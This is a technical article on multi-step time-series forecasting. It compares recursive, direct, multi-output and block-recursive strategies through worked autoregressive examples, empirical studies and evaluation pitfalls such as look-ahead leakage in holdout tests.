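Both strategies are unbiased to first order, but the recursive forecast is better by (1 − φ²)/*n* because it uses the fact that the two-step coefficient is the square of the one-step coefficient. The direct method estimates the two-step coefficient without using this relationship.

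The recursive forecast's advantage is tiny at two steps and grows with the horizon. With φ = 0.7 and *n* = 100 training points, the two-step errors are 1.510 for the recursive forecast and 1.515 for the direct one, a difference of about 0.3%. At twelve steps, estimation adds only about 0.06/*n* to the recursive forecast's error, because any estimate near 0.7 is close to zero when raised to the twelfth power. The direct method estimates that near-zero coefficient from heavily overlapping data, which adds 5.7/*n*. With 100 points, the direct forecast's error is about 3% higher.

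*Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, Chevillon's (2005) survey of the econometric literature, reports a result by Ing (2003) that in a stationary autoregression, the recursive forecast has a lower squared error than the direct forecast in large samples, as long as the model has at least as many lags as the true process. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* finds, in theory and simulations, that the recursive strategy gains most in small samples and at long horizons, because estimation error matters most there.

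The result depends on how the forecaster estimates the model. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, found that the recursive strategy may not be preferable in large samples, even when the model is correct. Chevillon explains that this exception applies to a stationary series with an estimated intercept, when the direct forecaster replaces least squares with a method that allows for the overlap between errors. The exception disappears for a random walk.

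### When the model leaves something out

Now suppose that the true series has two lags:

$$y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+0.3\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The forecaster still uses one. The autocorrelation at lag *h*, written ρₕ, is the correlation between values *h* steps apart. For this series, ρ₁ = 0.5/(1 − 0.3) = 0.714 and ρ₂ = 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.3 = 0.657.

The best one-lag forecast *h* steps ahead multiplies the latest value by the autocorrelation at lag *h*. With unlimited data, the direct method therefore uses a multiplier of 0.657 for two steps ahead. The recursive method uses 0.714 for one step and squares it for two, which gives 0.510. The square is too low because the one-lag model assumes that this month's sales affect the month after next only through next month's sales.

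For any two-step coefficient *c*, the expected squared error is

$$\gamma_0\left[(1-\rho_2^2)+(c-\rho_2)^2\right],$$

where γ₀ is the variance of the series, 2.244 here. The direct forecast has an error of 1.275 and the recursive forecast 1.323, or 3.8% more. Chevillon gives the ratio in a form that holds for any stationary series, from work by Bhansali:

$$\frac{\text{recursive}}{\text{direct}}=1+\frac{(\rho_2-\rho_1^2)^2}{1-\rho_2^2}.$$

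If the true series is a first-order moving average, where each value depends on the current shock and the one before, ρ₂ is zero and ρ₁ is at most 0.5, so the recursive forecast's error is at most 6.25% higher than the direct forecast's.

This bias does not shrink with more data, but it does change with the horizon, as the next table shows for the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3.

| Steps ahead | Best coefficient | Recursive coefficient | Extra error of the recursive forecast |
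|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.510 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.260 | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.339 | 0.133 | 4.8% |
| 12 | 0.130 | 0.018 | 1.3% |

Far enough ahead, neither model can forecast much, so it matters little which coefficient is wrong. Chevillon likewise concludes from the literature that the direct strategy's gains fade quickly as the horizon grows when the series is stationary. The gains last longer when the series has a feature that keeps the model wrong at every horizon. His examples are a random-walk component that the forecaster has not imposed on the model, correlated errors that the model ignores, and unnoticed shifts in the average level.

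### A small omission and a short series

In practice, the forecaster has both an incomplete model and too little data. Suppose the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.1, so the missing lag matters less. Then ρ₁ = 0.333 and ρ₂ = 0.2. The recursive forecaster's coefficient tends to 0.111 instead of 0.2, and the squared difference is 0.0079.

The direct coefficient has no such gap, but it is harder to estimate. Its variance is about 1.17/*n*, against 0.48/*n* for the recursive coefficient. The direct forecast becomes better once the extra variance falls below the squared bias:

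$$\frac{1.17-0.48}{n}<0.0079 .$$

This happens near *n* = 90. The table gives the approximate squared error of each forecast. The lowest error any one-lag forecast could reach is 1.091.

| Training points | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.118 | 1.135 |
| 60 | 1.109 | 1.113 |
| 90 | 1.106 | 1.106 |
| 200 | 1.103 | 1.098 |
| 1,000 | 1.100 | 1.092 |

The differences are small, at most about 1.5%. But for the same process, the more accurate method changes as the data grows. The company has 96 months of data at its first test origin, almost exactly where this switch happens.

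The sample size at which the direct forecast becomes more accurate than the recursive one also depends on the horizon. For the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, the direct forecast is more accurate at two steps for any sample size where the approximation holds. At twelve steps, the variances are about 4.65/*n* for the direct coefficient and 0.08/*n* for the recursive one, while the squared bias is 0.0126, so the direct forecast needs around 360 training points, or 30 years of monthly data, to become more accurate. A forecaster could reasonably use direct models for the first few months and a recursive one for the rest.

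### The fitting criterion

McElroy (2015), in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, asked whether recursive and direct forecasts differ because the forecaster uses different models, estimates their parameters differently, or turns the same parameters into forecasts by different formulas.

He found that iterating one-step forecasts gives exactly the same answer as the direct formula if the model and its parameters are the same and the forecaster knows the whole past of the series. With a short past, the answers can differ very slightly. For a model of changes driven by the latest two shocks, the two methods gave nearly identical weights to past data at horizons of two, three and six steps, even with only three or four observations.

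Recursive and direct forecasts use different parameter estimates because the recursive method minimises one-step errors and the direct method minimises errors *h* steps ahead. If the model is right, both sets of estimates approach the true parameters as data accumulates. If the model is wrong, there are no true parameters, and the two sets approach different values, called *pseudo-true values*.

For the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, fitting the one-lag model to one-step errors gives a coefficient of 0.714. Fitting the same model so that the coefficient's square forecasts best two steps ahead gives √0.657 = 0.811. The recursive forecast with this second coefficient has the same two-step error as the direct forecast, 1.275. However, its one-step error is 1.120, about 2% more than the 1.099 from a coefficient of 0.714.

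Ben Taieb and Atiya classify this recursive model with separate parameters for each horizon as its own strategy. Another version uses a single set of parameters and minimises the average error over all horizons. Neural network training is similar when the network runs several steps on its own forecasts and all the errors are penalised. A paper may therefore use "recursive" for a model trained on one-step errors or on multi-step errors, and McElroy's result implies that this difference in training matters more than whether the forecasts are iterated.

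He also worked out how much the criterion matters for seasonal data, which is closer to the company's problem. He assumed that the true process was the "airline model", a standard model of monthly series with a trend and a yearly pattern. He then fitted seven wrong seasonal models to it, each by its one-month errors and again by its twelve-month errors, assuming unlimited data. For forecasts a year ahead, the twelve-month criterion was better in every case, but usually not by much. He puts the improvement in mean squared error at roughly 15 to 25% for two of the models. For forecasts one month ahead, the one-month criterion was better, and much better for some of the models.

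These figures leave out estimation variance, and the multi-step criterion can be expensive on that side. Chevillon reports a formula from Tiao and Xu (1993) for exponential smoothing, which forecasts with a weighted average whose weights shrink by a factor θ for each step into the past. If that model is right, fitting θ to *h*-step errors multiplies the variance of the estimate by

$$1+(h-1)(1-\theta^2).$$

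With θ = 0.5 and *h* = 12, the variance is more than nine times as large. McElroy's advice follows from the same trade-off. Fitting to a particular horizon helps a forecaster who needs only that horizon, while one-step fitting is better for someone who needs forecasts at many horizons from a single set of parameters.

### The usual rule about bias and variance

Forecasters often say that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, and that direct forecasts have low bias and high variance. The AR(1) and the series with coefficients 0.3 and 0.1 fit this rule, but the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3 does not. Its recursive two-step coefficient has a variance of about 1.86/*n*, compared with 1.13/*n* for its direct coefficient, so the recursive forecast has both higher bias and higher variance. With 100 training points, the recursive forecast's error is about 1.365 and the direct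 forecast's is about 1.300.

Squaring the one-step coefficient explains this, because an error of *d* in the coefficient becomes an error of about 2ρ₁*d* in its square, which multiplies the variance by about 4ρ₁². For ρ₁ = 0.333 the factor is 0.44, and for ρ₁ = 0.714 it is 2.04. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) generalises the calculation. It shows that the variance of a recursive forecast is approximately the one-step variance times an amplification factor, computed from the derivatives of the *h*-step coefficients with respect to the one-step ones. The factor can be above or below one, so recursion can raise or lower the variance.

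To compare strategies, the forecaster also needs the direct model's variance. For the linear case, Green and colleagues give a formula that treats the direct model's errors as independent. In the AR(1), it gives (1 + φ²)/*n*, but the correct value is (1 + 3φ²)/*n*. The formula would make the direct forecast look better whenever φ is above 0.58, although the recursive forecast is better at every φ. Anyone using their method to choose a strategy should allow for the correlation between errors from overlapping forecast periods.

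*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* departs from the rule in another way. In its table of properties, the recursive strategy has neither low bias nor low variance. Yet in its simulations of a linear autoregression at the highest noise level, the recursive forecast had a lower total error than the paper's proposed method, a single model that takes the horizon as an input.

### Whether recursion has to be biased

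The other half of the rule is that recursion means high bias. Green and colleagues argue that for linear models there is no difference in what they call the structural gap, the distance between the best possible forecast and the best forecast that any member of the model class can make. They take a model with two lags, with coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂. Two steps of recursion give

$$\hat y_{t+2}=(b_1^2+b_2)\,y_t+b_1b_2\,y_{t-1}.$$

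A direct two-step model can have any coefficients α₁ and α₂. To match them, the recursive forecaster needs *b*₂ = α₁ − *b*₁² and

$$b_1^3-\alpha_1b_1+\alpha_2=0 .$$

A cubic equation with real coefficients always has a real solution, so some two-lag model reproduces any direct forecast two steps ahead.

Their proof covers two lags and two steps, and it doesn't carry over to a model with one lag. A one-lag recursive model with coefficient *b* has a two-step coefficient of *b*², which cannot be negative. Suppose each value is −0.5 times the value two steps earlier plus a shock with variance 1. The autocorrelation is then 0 at lag one and −0.5 at lag two. A direct two-step forecast with a coefficient of −0.5 reaches the lowest possible mean squared error, 1. The best one-lag recursive model for two-step forecasts has a coefficient of 0 and an error of 1.33. Findley pointed this out in 1983,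 according to Chevillon. When the horizon is even and the autocorrelation at that lag is negative, the best one-lag recursive model forecasts the average every time.

The proof concerns the best model in the class, which one-step fitting may not select. The series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3 has no structural gap at two steps, because a one-lag model with a coefficient of 0.811 matches the direct forecast exactly. One-step fitting gives 0.714 instead, so the recursive forecast is biased. An ordinary recursive forecast can therefore be worse than a direct one even with no structural gap and unlimited data.

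Nonlinear models have a further source of bias, which remains even if the forecaster knows the one-step model perfectly. Suppose next month's value is a curve *f* of this month's plus a shock. A recursive forecaster puts the forecast for next month into the curve, but next month's actual value will be above or below the forecast, and on a curve those two deviations don't cancel. Ben Taieb and Atiya show that the best two-step forecast is approximately

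$$f(f(y_t))+\tfrac12\sigma^2f'',$$

where σ² is the variance of the shocks and *f*″ measures the curvature. Recursion leaves out the second term. For *f*(*y*) = *y*²/4 and σ² = 1, every two-step forecast is too low by 0.25. A forecaster can avoid this by simulating many possible values for next month, running each one through the curve, and averaging the results.

However, applying a nonlinear model twice can produce functions that a single application cannot. Green and colleagues use a model with two lags and their product, *b*₁*y*ₜ + *b*₂*y*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₃*y*ₜ*y*ₜ₋₁. Two steps of recursion give a formula with five terms, including the square of the latest value, while the direct model of the same form has three. The coefficients of those five terms depend on only three parameters, so the recursive formula fits some processes better than the direct model and others worse. In simulations on randomly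 drawn processes, each strategy had the lower error on some. Green and colleagues drew those processes mostly from the range of coefficients that the recursion can produce, which probably favored the recursive strategy.

They also ran a test on real data, a widely used series of electricity-transformer readings. They trained neural networks with two hidden units to forecast two steps ahead from the last 50 readings, and repeated the training with 50 random seeds. The recursive network had lower error on average, and its test error varied more from seed to seed, which is the reverse of the usual rule. But they trained the recursive network on its errors over both steps, not on its one-step errors, and their "direct" network was a multi-output model that forecast both steps. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about a recursive model fitted the ordinary way. Both networks also had too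 little capacity by design, and that is when the extra shapes from recursion help most.

### Noise in the measurements

In simulations by Green and colleagues, the recursive strategy did better when shocks stayed in the system, and the direct strategy did better when noise affected only a single observation. This finding is useful for sales data.

Noise in the recorded data can make a recursive forecast less accurate than a direct one. Suppose the underlying level of sales follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.9, but 30% of the variance in the recorded figures is one-off noise, for instance from orders that happened to fall on the last day of the month. The noise multiplies every autocorrelation by 0.7, so the recorded series has ρ₁ = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and ρ₂ = 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.567. A direct two-step forecast from the latest value uses ρ₂ as its coefficient. A recursive forecast with a one-lag model uses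 ρ₁² = 0.397, which applies the factor of 0.7 twice, and its squared error is 4.3% higher.

A model with more lags can average out much of this noise, which is why adding lags often helps the recursive strategy. Adding lags is also the natural fix when the model has left one out. In the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, a two-lag model would lower the two-step error to 1.25, below that of either one-lag forecast, and remove the recursive forecast's bias.

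The company can check whether a lag is missing by adding it to the regression and testing its coefficient, using only the estimation window. With 96 months of data, a test at the 5% level would detect a second-lag coefficient of 0.3 nearly nine times in ten, but a coefficient of 0.1 only about one time in six.

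## What comparisons of the strategies have found

Whether recursive or direct forecasts do better depends on what the model leaves out and how much data there is, so the company can't tell from theory which will forecast its sales better. Researchers have compared the strategies on many series and reached different conclusions, partly because they used different models.

### 170 economic series

*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, by Marcellino, Stock and Watson, used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. The largest earlier study they knew of covered nine series.

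They forecast each series from its own past, using 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number of lags chosen by AIC or BIC. Both criteria reward a good fit and penalise each extra coefficient, but BIC's penalty is heavier, so it usually picks fewer lags. For most series, the first forecast origin was January 1979, after about 19 years of data. They moved the origin forward one month at a time, re-estimating on an expanding window.

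The table gives the MSE of the direct forecast divided by that of the recursive forecast, averaged over the 170 series. Values above 1 favour the recursive strategy.

| Lags | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

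For forecasts up to a year ahead, the two strategies' errors differed by 3% or less on average. At 24 months the recursive strategy was clearly more accurate, and for one series in ten the direct forecast's error was at least 20% higher than the recursive forecast's. Among the eight methods formed by combining each strategy with four lag rules, a recursive method had the lowest error for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months.

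The 35 series on prices, wages and money were the exception. With 4 lags, the direct forecast's MSE a year ahead was 13% lower than the recursive forecast's. But a recursive model with 12 lags had an MSE 20% lower than the 4-lag recursive model's. A direct model with 12 lags lowered it by 21%, so the extra lags provided nearly all of the improvement.

The likely reason is that data from many months back still help predict these series. For the eight price and wage series where the direct strategy helped most, Marcellino, Stock and Watson fitted models in which the weight on past months shrinks by a constant factor with each month further back. The factor was above 0.9 in several of these models. At 0.9, the weight is still 66% of its starting value after four months and 28% after twelve, so a 4-lag model leaves out a lot of useful history.

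This test has 264 origins at the 24-month horizon but only 11 non-overlapping 24-month periods, and the same recessions affect most of the series. To allow for this, the researchers generated 200 artificial datasets in which the recursive model was exactly right and the series moved together much as the real ones do, then repeated the comparison on each. At 3 months, direct forecasts with 4 lags had an average advantage of 1%, which was larger than in at least 99.5% of the artificial datasets. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to matter in practice.

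They also tried models with two variables, using 2,000 pairs of series. With 12 lags, the direct forecast's MSE at 24 months was on average 16% higher than the recursive forecast's, compared with 10% higher for single-series models. Each two-variable regression has about twice as many coefficients, so losing training rows at long horizons reduces accuracy more.

### Shorter histories

The company has only eight years of data at its first test origin. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann measured how the length of the history affects the comparison between recursive and direct forecasts. They simulated a series that depends on its own past and on two other variables, then forecast it from its own past, with AIC choosing up to 12 lags. They repeated this 10,000 times for each design. The table shows how much higher the direct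 forecast's MSE was than the recursive forecast's when the series was highly predictable.

| Observations | 3 steps ahead | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.2% | 7.7% | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| 120 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| 240 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

With 60 observations, a direct model for 24 steps ahead has at most 36 training rows, which explains the 40%.

They then returned to the 170 economic series with sliding estimation windows of 10 or 20 years. With AIC choosing the lags, the direct forecast's average error 12 months ahead was about 8% higher than the recursive forecast's with 10 years of data and 4% higher with 20. At 24 months, the gaps were 22% and 11%. At 3 and 6 months, the direct forecast was up to 2% worse with 10 years of data and no worse with 20. BIC chose only about two lags, and with 20 years of data the direct forecast then did better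 at every horizon beyond one month. This fits the earlier finding that direct forecasts help when a model has too few lags.

Tests of equal accuracy between the recursive AIC forecast and several alternatives usually found a significant difference for only 15% to 20% of the individual series, even with up to 24 years of monthly forecast origins. For the rest, there was not enough evidence to say which method was more accurate.

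### Predictors that matter later

The direct strategy has a clearer advantage when the forecaster chooses among several predictors. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann simulated a chain of four variables in which the fourth affects the third, the third affects the second, and the second affects the first, which is the target. The third and fourth variables add nothing to a one-step forecast that already uses the first two, so a forecaster who picks predictors by their one-step fit will tend to drop them, though both help to forecast the target several steps ahead.

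In the highly predictable version of this system, the direct forecast's MSE six steps ahead was equal to the recursive forecast's with 60 observations, 6.5% lower with 120 and 8.5% lower with 240. At 24 steps, the recursive forecast was better again, even with 240 observations. The company could face this problem if its sales depend on contracts that customers sign months earlier, because a search based on one-month forecasts could easily discard the contract figures.

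The researchers also summarised the 170 real series in five factors, one for each group of related series, and added them to the forecasting models. Recursive forecasts from these models were better on average with 10-year windows, and direct forecasts were better at most horizons with 20-year windows. Adding the factors often mattered more than the choice of strategy. For four of the five groups, recursive AIC models that could use the factors beat recursive models without them at every horizon. Prices, wages and money were again the exception.

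### Nonlinear models

Studies of nonlinear models disagree about which strategy is better. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) lists earlier studies that favoured the recursive strategy, others that favoured the direct one, and some that disagreed about whether multi-output models were better or worse than both. These studies used different data and learning methods, so they could not settle the question.

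The review's own test used one learning method on the 111 daily series of cash-machine withdrawals from the NN5 forecasting competition. The method finds past stretches that resemble the most recent days and bases its forecast on what followed them. The multi-output version combines the whole 56-day sequences that followed, which helps preserve their usual shape.

The table gives the average errors on the competition's 56 hidden days when the researchers averaged several models and did not select inputs any further. The measure is SMAPE, which expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value.

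| Strategy | Seasonal pattern left in | Seasonal pattern removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 23.7 | 21.4 |
| Direct | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Hybrid (direct, with earlier forecasts as inputs) | 40.4 | 21.6 |
| Direct in blocks, block length selected | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Multi-output | 21.6 | 20.3 |

Multi-output forecasts beat recursive and direct ones by 1 to 2 points. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting improved the multi-output forecasts by a similar amount, and it also improved the hybrid strategy, which had performed poorly without it.

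Ben Taieb and colleagues also tested the strategies on the preceding 56 days, using forecasts from three origins one week apart that all ended on the same day. That amounts to little more than one test period, and all 111 series cover the same dates. Still, the multi-output strategies had the lowest errors in both periods. The evidence comparing recursive and direct forecasts is weaker. The recursive strategy usually had the lower error, but with the seasonal pattern left in, as in the first column of the table, its error was 0.2 points lower than the direct strategy's in the earlier period and 0.7 points higher in the later one.

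Because the review used only one learning method, its result may partly reflect how well multi-output forecasting suits a method that looks up past sequences. Ben Taieb and Atiya later tried nearest-neighbour models and small neural networks. They simulated one linear and two nonlinear processes, with training series of 50, 100 and 400 observations. For each length they generated 2,000 training series so they could measure bias and variance separately.

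The recursive strategy generally had the highest variance, which grew with the horizon. Its relative performance was best on short series and usually declined as the series got longer. It did better when the model could represent the true process, as the neural networks could for the linear process and one of the nonlinear ones. The direct strategy's relative performance improved steadily with series length, and at 400 observations it generally had the lowest bias.

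The multi-output strategy generally had low variance because it fits one set of parameters to the errors at every horizon. For example, with a series of 50 observations, a ten-step forecast, and a network with two lags and two hidden units, the direct model for the tenth step has 39 training errors for 9 parameters, or 4.3 per parameter. The multi-output network has 390 errors for 36 parameters, or 10.8 per parameter. These ratios overstate the gain because errors at neighbouring horizons are correlated.

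The multi-output strategy had a large bias at the first few horizons. Training minimises the total squared error, and errors at distant horizons are larger, so training favours those horizons over the near ones. Ben Taieb and Atiya recommend training a model for each horizon on that horizon and its two neighbours, a compromise that gave good results in most of their conditions.

The simulations used so many series that chance had little effect on these results. But the processes had no trend, and two of the three came from models fitted to the same annual sunspot record. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the effect of series length than about which strategy would suit sales data.

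### Recursion in blocks

Neural networks for long forecasts now usually produce the whole horizon at once. Their designers call this "direct forecasting", although it is the multi-output strategy. Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) compared it with block recursion, in which a network forecasts one block of steps at a time and uses each block as input for the next, in *To See Far, Look Close*. With blocks of 96 steps, a network needs eight rounds to reach step 720.

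They tried block lengths of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps on eight published networks. For six of the networks, the table compares forecasting 720 steps in blocks of 96 with forecasting them all at once. All of them used the previous 720 steps as inputs. The figures are MSEs on standardised data. ETTh1 is a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and the weather readings are ten minutes apart.

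| Network | ETTh1, blocks of 96 | ETTh1, all at once | Weather, blocks of 96 | Weather, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.481 | 0.488 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
| PatchTST | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| iTransformer | 0.476 | 0.553 | 0.382 | 0.352 |
| TimeMixer | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.313 |
| SparseTSF | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| TimeEmb | 0.440 | 0.470 | 0.321 | 0.317 |

Block recursion reduced the error of all eight networks on the transformer data, by 1% to 14%. On the weather data, it increased the error of six networks by up to 9% and slightly lowered the mean absolute error of the other two. Longer blocks worked better on the weather data, and PatchTST with blocks of 192 steps had a mean squared error of 0.331, lower than when it forecast all steps at once.

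Ma and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that block recursion is better in general. One of their arguments is that matching the block length to the horizon gave the best result in only 23% of cases on the transformer data and 30% on the weather data. But they compared four block lengths, so the matching length would give the best result about 25% of the time if all four were equally good.

They also report that a single block-recursive model beat separately trained multi-output models in more than 80% of comparisons with the same input length. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the model that most often had the best score among up to 16 combinations of input and block length, and they counted ties as wins. In another experiment, they extended the horizon until the data had room for only one forecast, and a result from a single forecast is weak evidence.

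On the other hand, they kept the networks' published settings, which the designers had presumably tuned for forecasting the whole horizon at once. That would have put block recursion at a disadvantage.

Their explanation for the gains is convincing. A PatchTST network trained on all 720 steps of the transformer data had an MSE of 0.479 over the first 96 steps, compared with 0.405 for one trained on only those 96 steps. The researchers also examined how the errors in each part of the horizon change the network's parameters during training. The changes from different parts were nearly unrelated and sometimes opposed each other, and the combined change followed the most distant part most closely. Ben Taieb and Atiya found the same imbalance in much smaller models.

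Block recursion needs a long input, because if the input and the block are both 96 steps long, the network's input from the second round on consists entirely of its own forecasts. With the shortest inputs, forecasting the whole horizon at once did better on road traffic and weekly influenza data. Forecasters should therefore tune the block length on a validation window, as the Stratify framework does.

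### A model that takes the horizon as an input

*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* proposes a model that uses the same parameters for every horizon. The model computes one set of numbers from the history and another from the horizon, then takes their dot product. For a fair comparison, Wolff and colleagues kept the part of the network that processes the history the same and changed only the part that produces the forecasts.

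Each strategy was trained on horizons 1 to 12 of five simulated processes. The new model's root mean squared error was 2% to 5% lower than that of the better of the direct and multi-output models, and the recursive model had the highest error on all five processes. At horizons 13 to 24, which the direct and multi-output models cannot forecast without retraining, the new model's error was 3% to 7% lower than the recursive model's.

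These processes suit the new model because their expected values change smoothly with the horizon. When Wolff and colleagues repeated Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations at the highest noise level, the new model's variance was about 40% to 55% lower than the direct model's, but it still did not beat the recursive model on the linear process. They describe the new model's accuracy as competitive on 16 large datasets from the M forecasting competitions.

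### When each strategy has tended to win

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how different models behave when they run on their own forecasts. In a stationary linear model, the forecasts settle towards the average, so errors in the coefficients matter less with each step. In a flexible nonlinear model, each forecast can move the inputs further from the training data, and the variance can grow with every round. This difference helps explain why recursion did well over 24 steps in the economic studies and poorly over 56 steps in the NN5 review. Block recursion reduces the number of rounds.

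The **recursive strategy** has done better than the direct strategy with linear models when the history is short, the horizon is long and the model has enough lags. With 10 years of monthly data, its advantage a year ahead was roughly 5% to 8% of the MSE. One-off noise in the recorded figures puts it at a disadvantage when the model has few lags.

The direct strategy has done best when the history is long, the horizon is short or medium, and either the model has too few lags or some predictors take several months to have an effect. It has also done better with nonlinear models fitted to several hundred observations. If lags are missing, adding them to a recursive model is often better than switching to the direct strategy.

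Multi-output and block methods have worked best with nonlinear models that must forecast many steps ahead. Sharing parameters helps most when the series is short or noisy. If the first few steps matter most, shorter blocks are safer than forecasting the whole horizon at once.

The company's regression has 12 lags, a 12-month horizon and 96 months of data at the first test origin, so these studies favour the recursive strategy. Its 24 test months are far too few to detect an advantage of 5% to 8%. The company could reasonably start with the recursive forecast and switch only if direct forecasts do much better on the validation window, or if it has a predictor that takes months to affect sales.

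## Comparing recursive and direct methods on the same holdout

Holding out more months for testing leaves less data for fitting, which usually reduces the accuracy of direct models more than that of recursive ones. The length of the test window can therefore determine which method looks better.

### When the window picks the winner

Take the series with coefficients 0.3 and 0.1. At about 90 training points, the direct forecast from a one-lag model becomes more accurate two months ahead than the recursive one. If the company's sales followed this process, the expected squared errors would be:

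| How the company fits the models | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the first 60 months | 1.109 | 1.113 |
| Every month, as the data grows from 60 to 118 months | 1.106 | 1.106 |
| Once, on the first 96 months | 1.106 | 1.105 |
| On all 120 months, for the real forecast | 1.104 | 1.102 |

If the company holds out 60 of its 120 months and fits each method once on the rest, the recursive method has the lower expected error. But the company will refit on all 120 months before it forecasts next year, and with that much data the direct method is better. The company would therefore choose the wrong method even if the test had no noise. If it refits every month during the test, the two methods tie, because they are then trained on roughly 86 months on average.

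The gap between the two methods is 0.4% of the squared error with 60 months of data and 0.2% with 120. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, ask what has improved when a model lowers its MSE by 0.003, which is about the size of the gaps here. Even with unlimited data, the two methods multiply the latest value by different numbers (0.111 and 0.2), and the difference between their squared errors varies from month to month with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A window of 60 independent points can reliably detect a gap of 0.36 standard deviations, or about 6% of the squared error. Detecting the 0.4% gap would take about 19,000 independent months. The winner here would be decided by chance, and the company would lose almost nothing by choosing either method.

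The length of the estimation window matters more when the model has more coefficients and the horizon is longer. In simulations by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, the recursive forecast's advantage over the direct forecast one year ahead was about three times as large with 60 observations as with 120. A company that held out half of its 120 months of data could therefore choose the right method but estimate its advantage at about three times what it would be with all 120 months.

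The company can check for this by repeating the comparison with estimation windows of different lengths, such as 48, 72 and 96 months, using the same forecast origins and targets each time. If the recursive method's lead shrinks as the windows get longer, it will probably be smaller still with 120 months. Green and colleagues compared their two neural networks in this way, plotting the ratio of recursive to direct error against the amount of training data.

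### Actual values from after the origin

A recursive forecast of month 110 from an origin at month 108 has to use the forecast for month 109, because that month's sales are not yet known. An evaluator can easily use the actual figure by mistake. This happens when they build a table with one row per month and a column for the previous month's sales, then have the model predict every row of the test window. Each row holds the actual previous value, so every prediction is a one-month-ahead forecast, even if it is reported as multi-step.

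In the next table, a model forecasts each month's sales as 10 plus 0.8 times the previous month's. Sales at the origin were 50.

| Month | Actual | Recursive forecast | Error | Forecast from actual values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 110 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 54 | 6 |
| 111 | 64 | 50 | 14 | 58 | 6 |

The recursive forecast has an MAE of 9.7, but the mistaken version has an MAE of 5.7. A direct method with an MAE of 8 would be more accurate than the recursive forecast but would look worse when compared with the mistaken version.

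The gap between one-step and multi-step accuracy is also large on real data. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) reports that its networks explained about 95% of the variance one step ahead and about 80% several steps ahead, where the root mean squared error was roughly twice as large. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, shows a similar gap on a series of 1,000 points. The one-step predictions look good to the end of the series, but forecasts made from the model's own outputs are nearly useless beyond four steps.

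A recursive error that stays flat as the horizon grows is a warning sign. For a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, the squared error at twelve months should be about 4.8 times the squared error at one month.

The evaluator can also check for leakage by choosing one origin, replacing every later value in the input data with an absurd number such as −9,999, and rerunning everything, including the fitting. The evaluator keeps the actual values elsewhere for scoring. If any forecast from that origin changes, the method is using data from after the origin. In a rolling-origin test, each new origin may use the months before it.

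### Training targets from after the origin

A direct model's training targets can include data from after the forecast origin. If the evaluator forgets to drop the last eleven rows for the twelve-month model at an origin in month 96, the model trains on sales from months 97 to 107, which the test also scores at shorter horizons. The recursive model avoids this leak because its last training target is month 96.

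Counting each model's training pairs reveals the mistake. The count should fall from 84 to 73 as the horizon grows from one month to twelve. If the log shows 84 pairs for all twelve models, some of them were trained on values from after the forecast origin.

Good software doesn't always prevent this. 4Cast Lab, a free forecasting program described in Gogas (2026), makes direct forecasts but removes the last *h* − 1 training rows only if the user requests it. Its rolling-origin evaluation avoids the problem by fitting each direct model only on rows whose targets are already known at the origin.

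Having fewer training pairs is a real cost of the direct strategy, so the evaluator shouldn't shorten the recursive model's data to match.

### Future values of other variables

Many models also use *covariates*, other variables such as prices, temperature or advertising. A direct model can forecast December from the covariates known in January. A recursive model usually needs new covariate values at every step, so the forecaster has to supply them for the months in between. An evaluator working with old data already has the actual values and may use them.

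Energy forecasting studies commonly use weather data that would not be available when the forecast is made. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses a reconstruction of past weather as if it were a perfect forecast, and notes that this is common but that the data would not be available in practice. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) forecasts four days ahead using weather forecasts made only one to three hours in advance, and therefore labels its results "ex-post". Even with that disclosure, a comparison would be unfair if only one method had those inputs.

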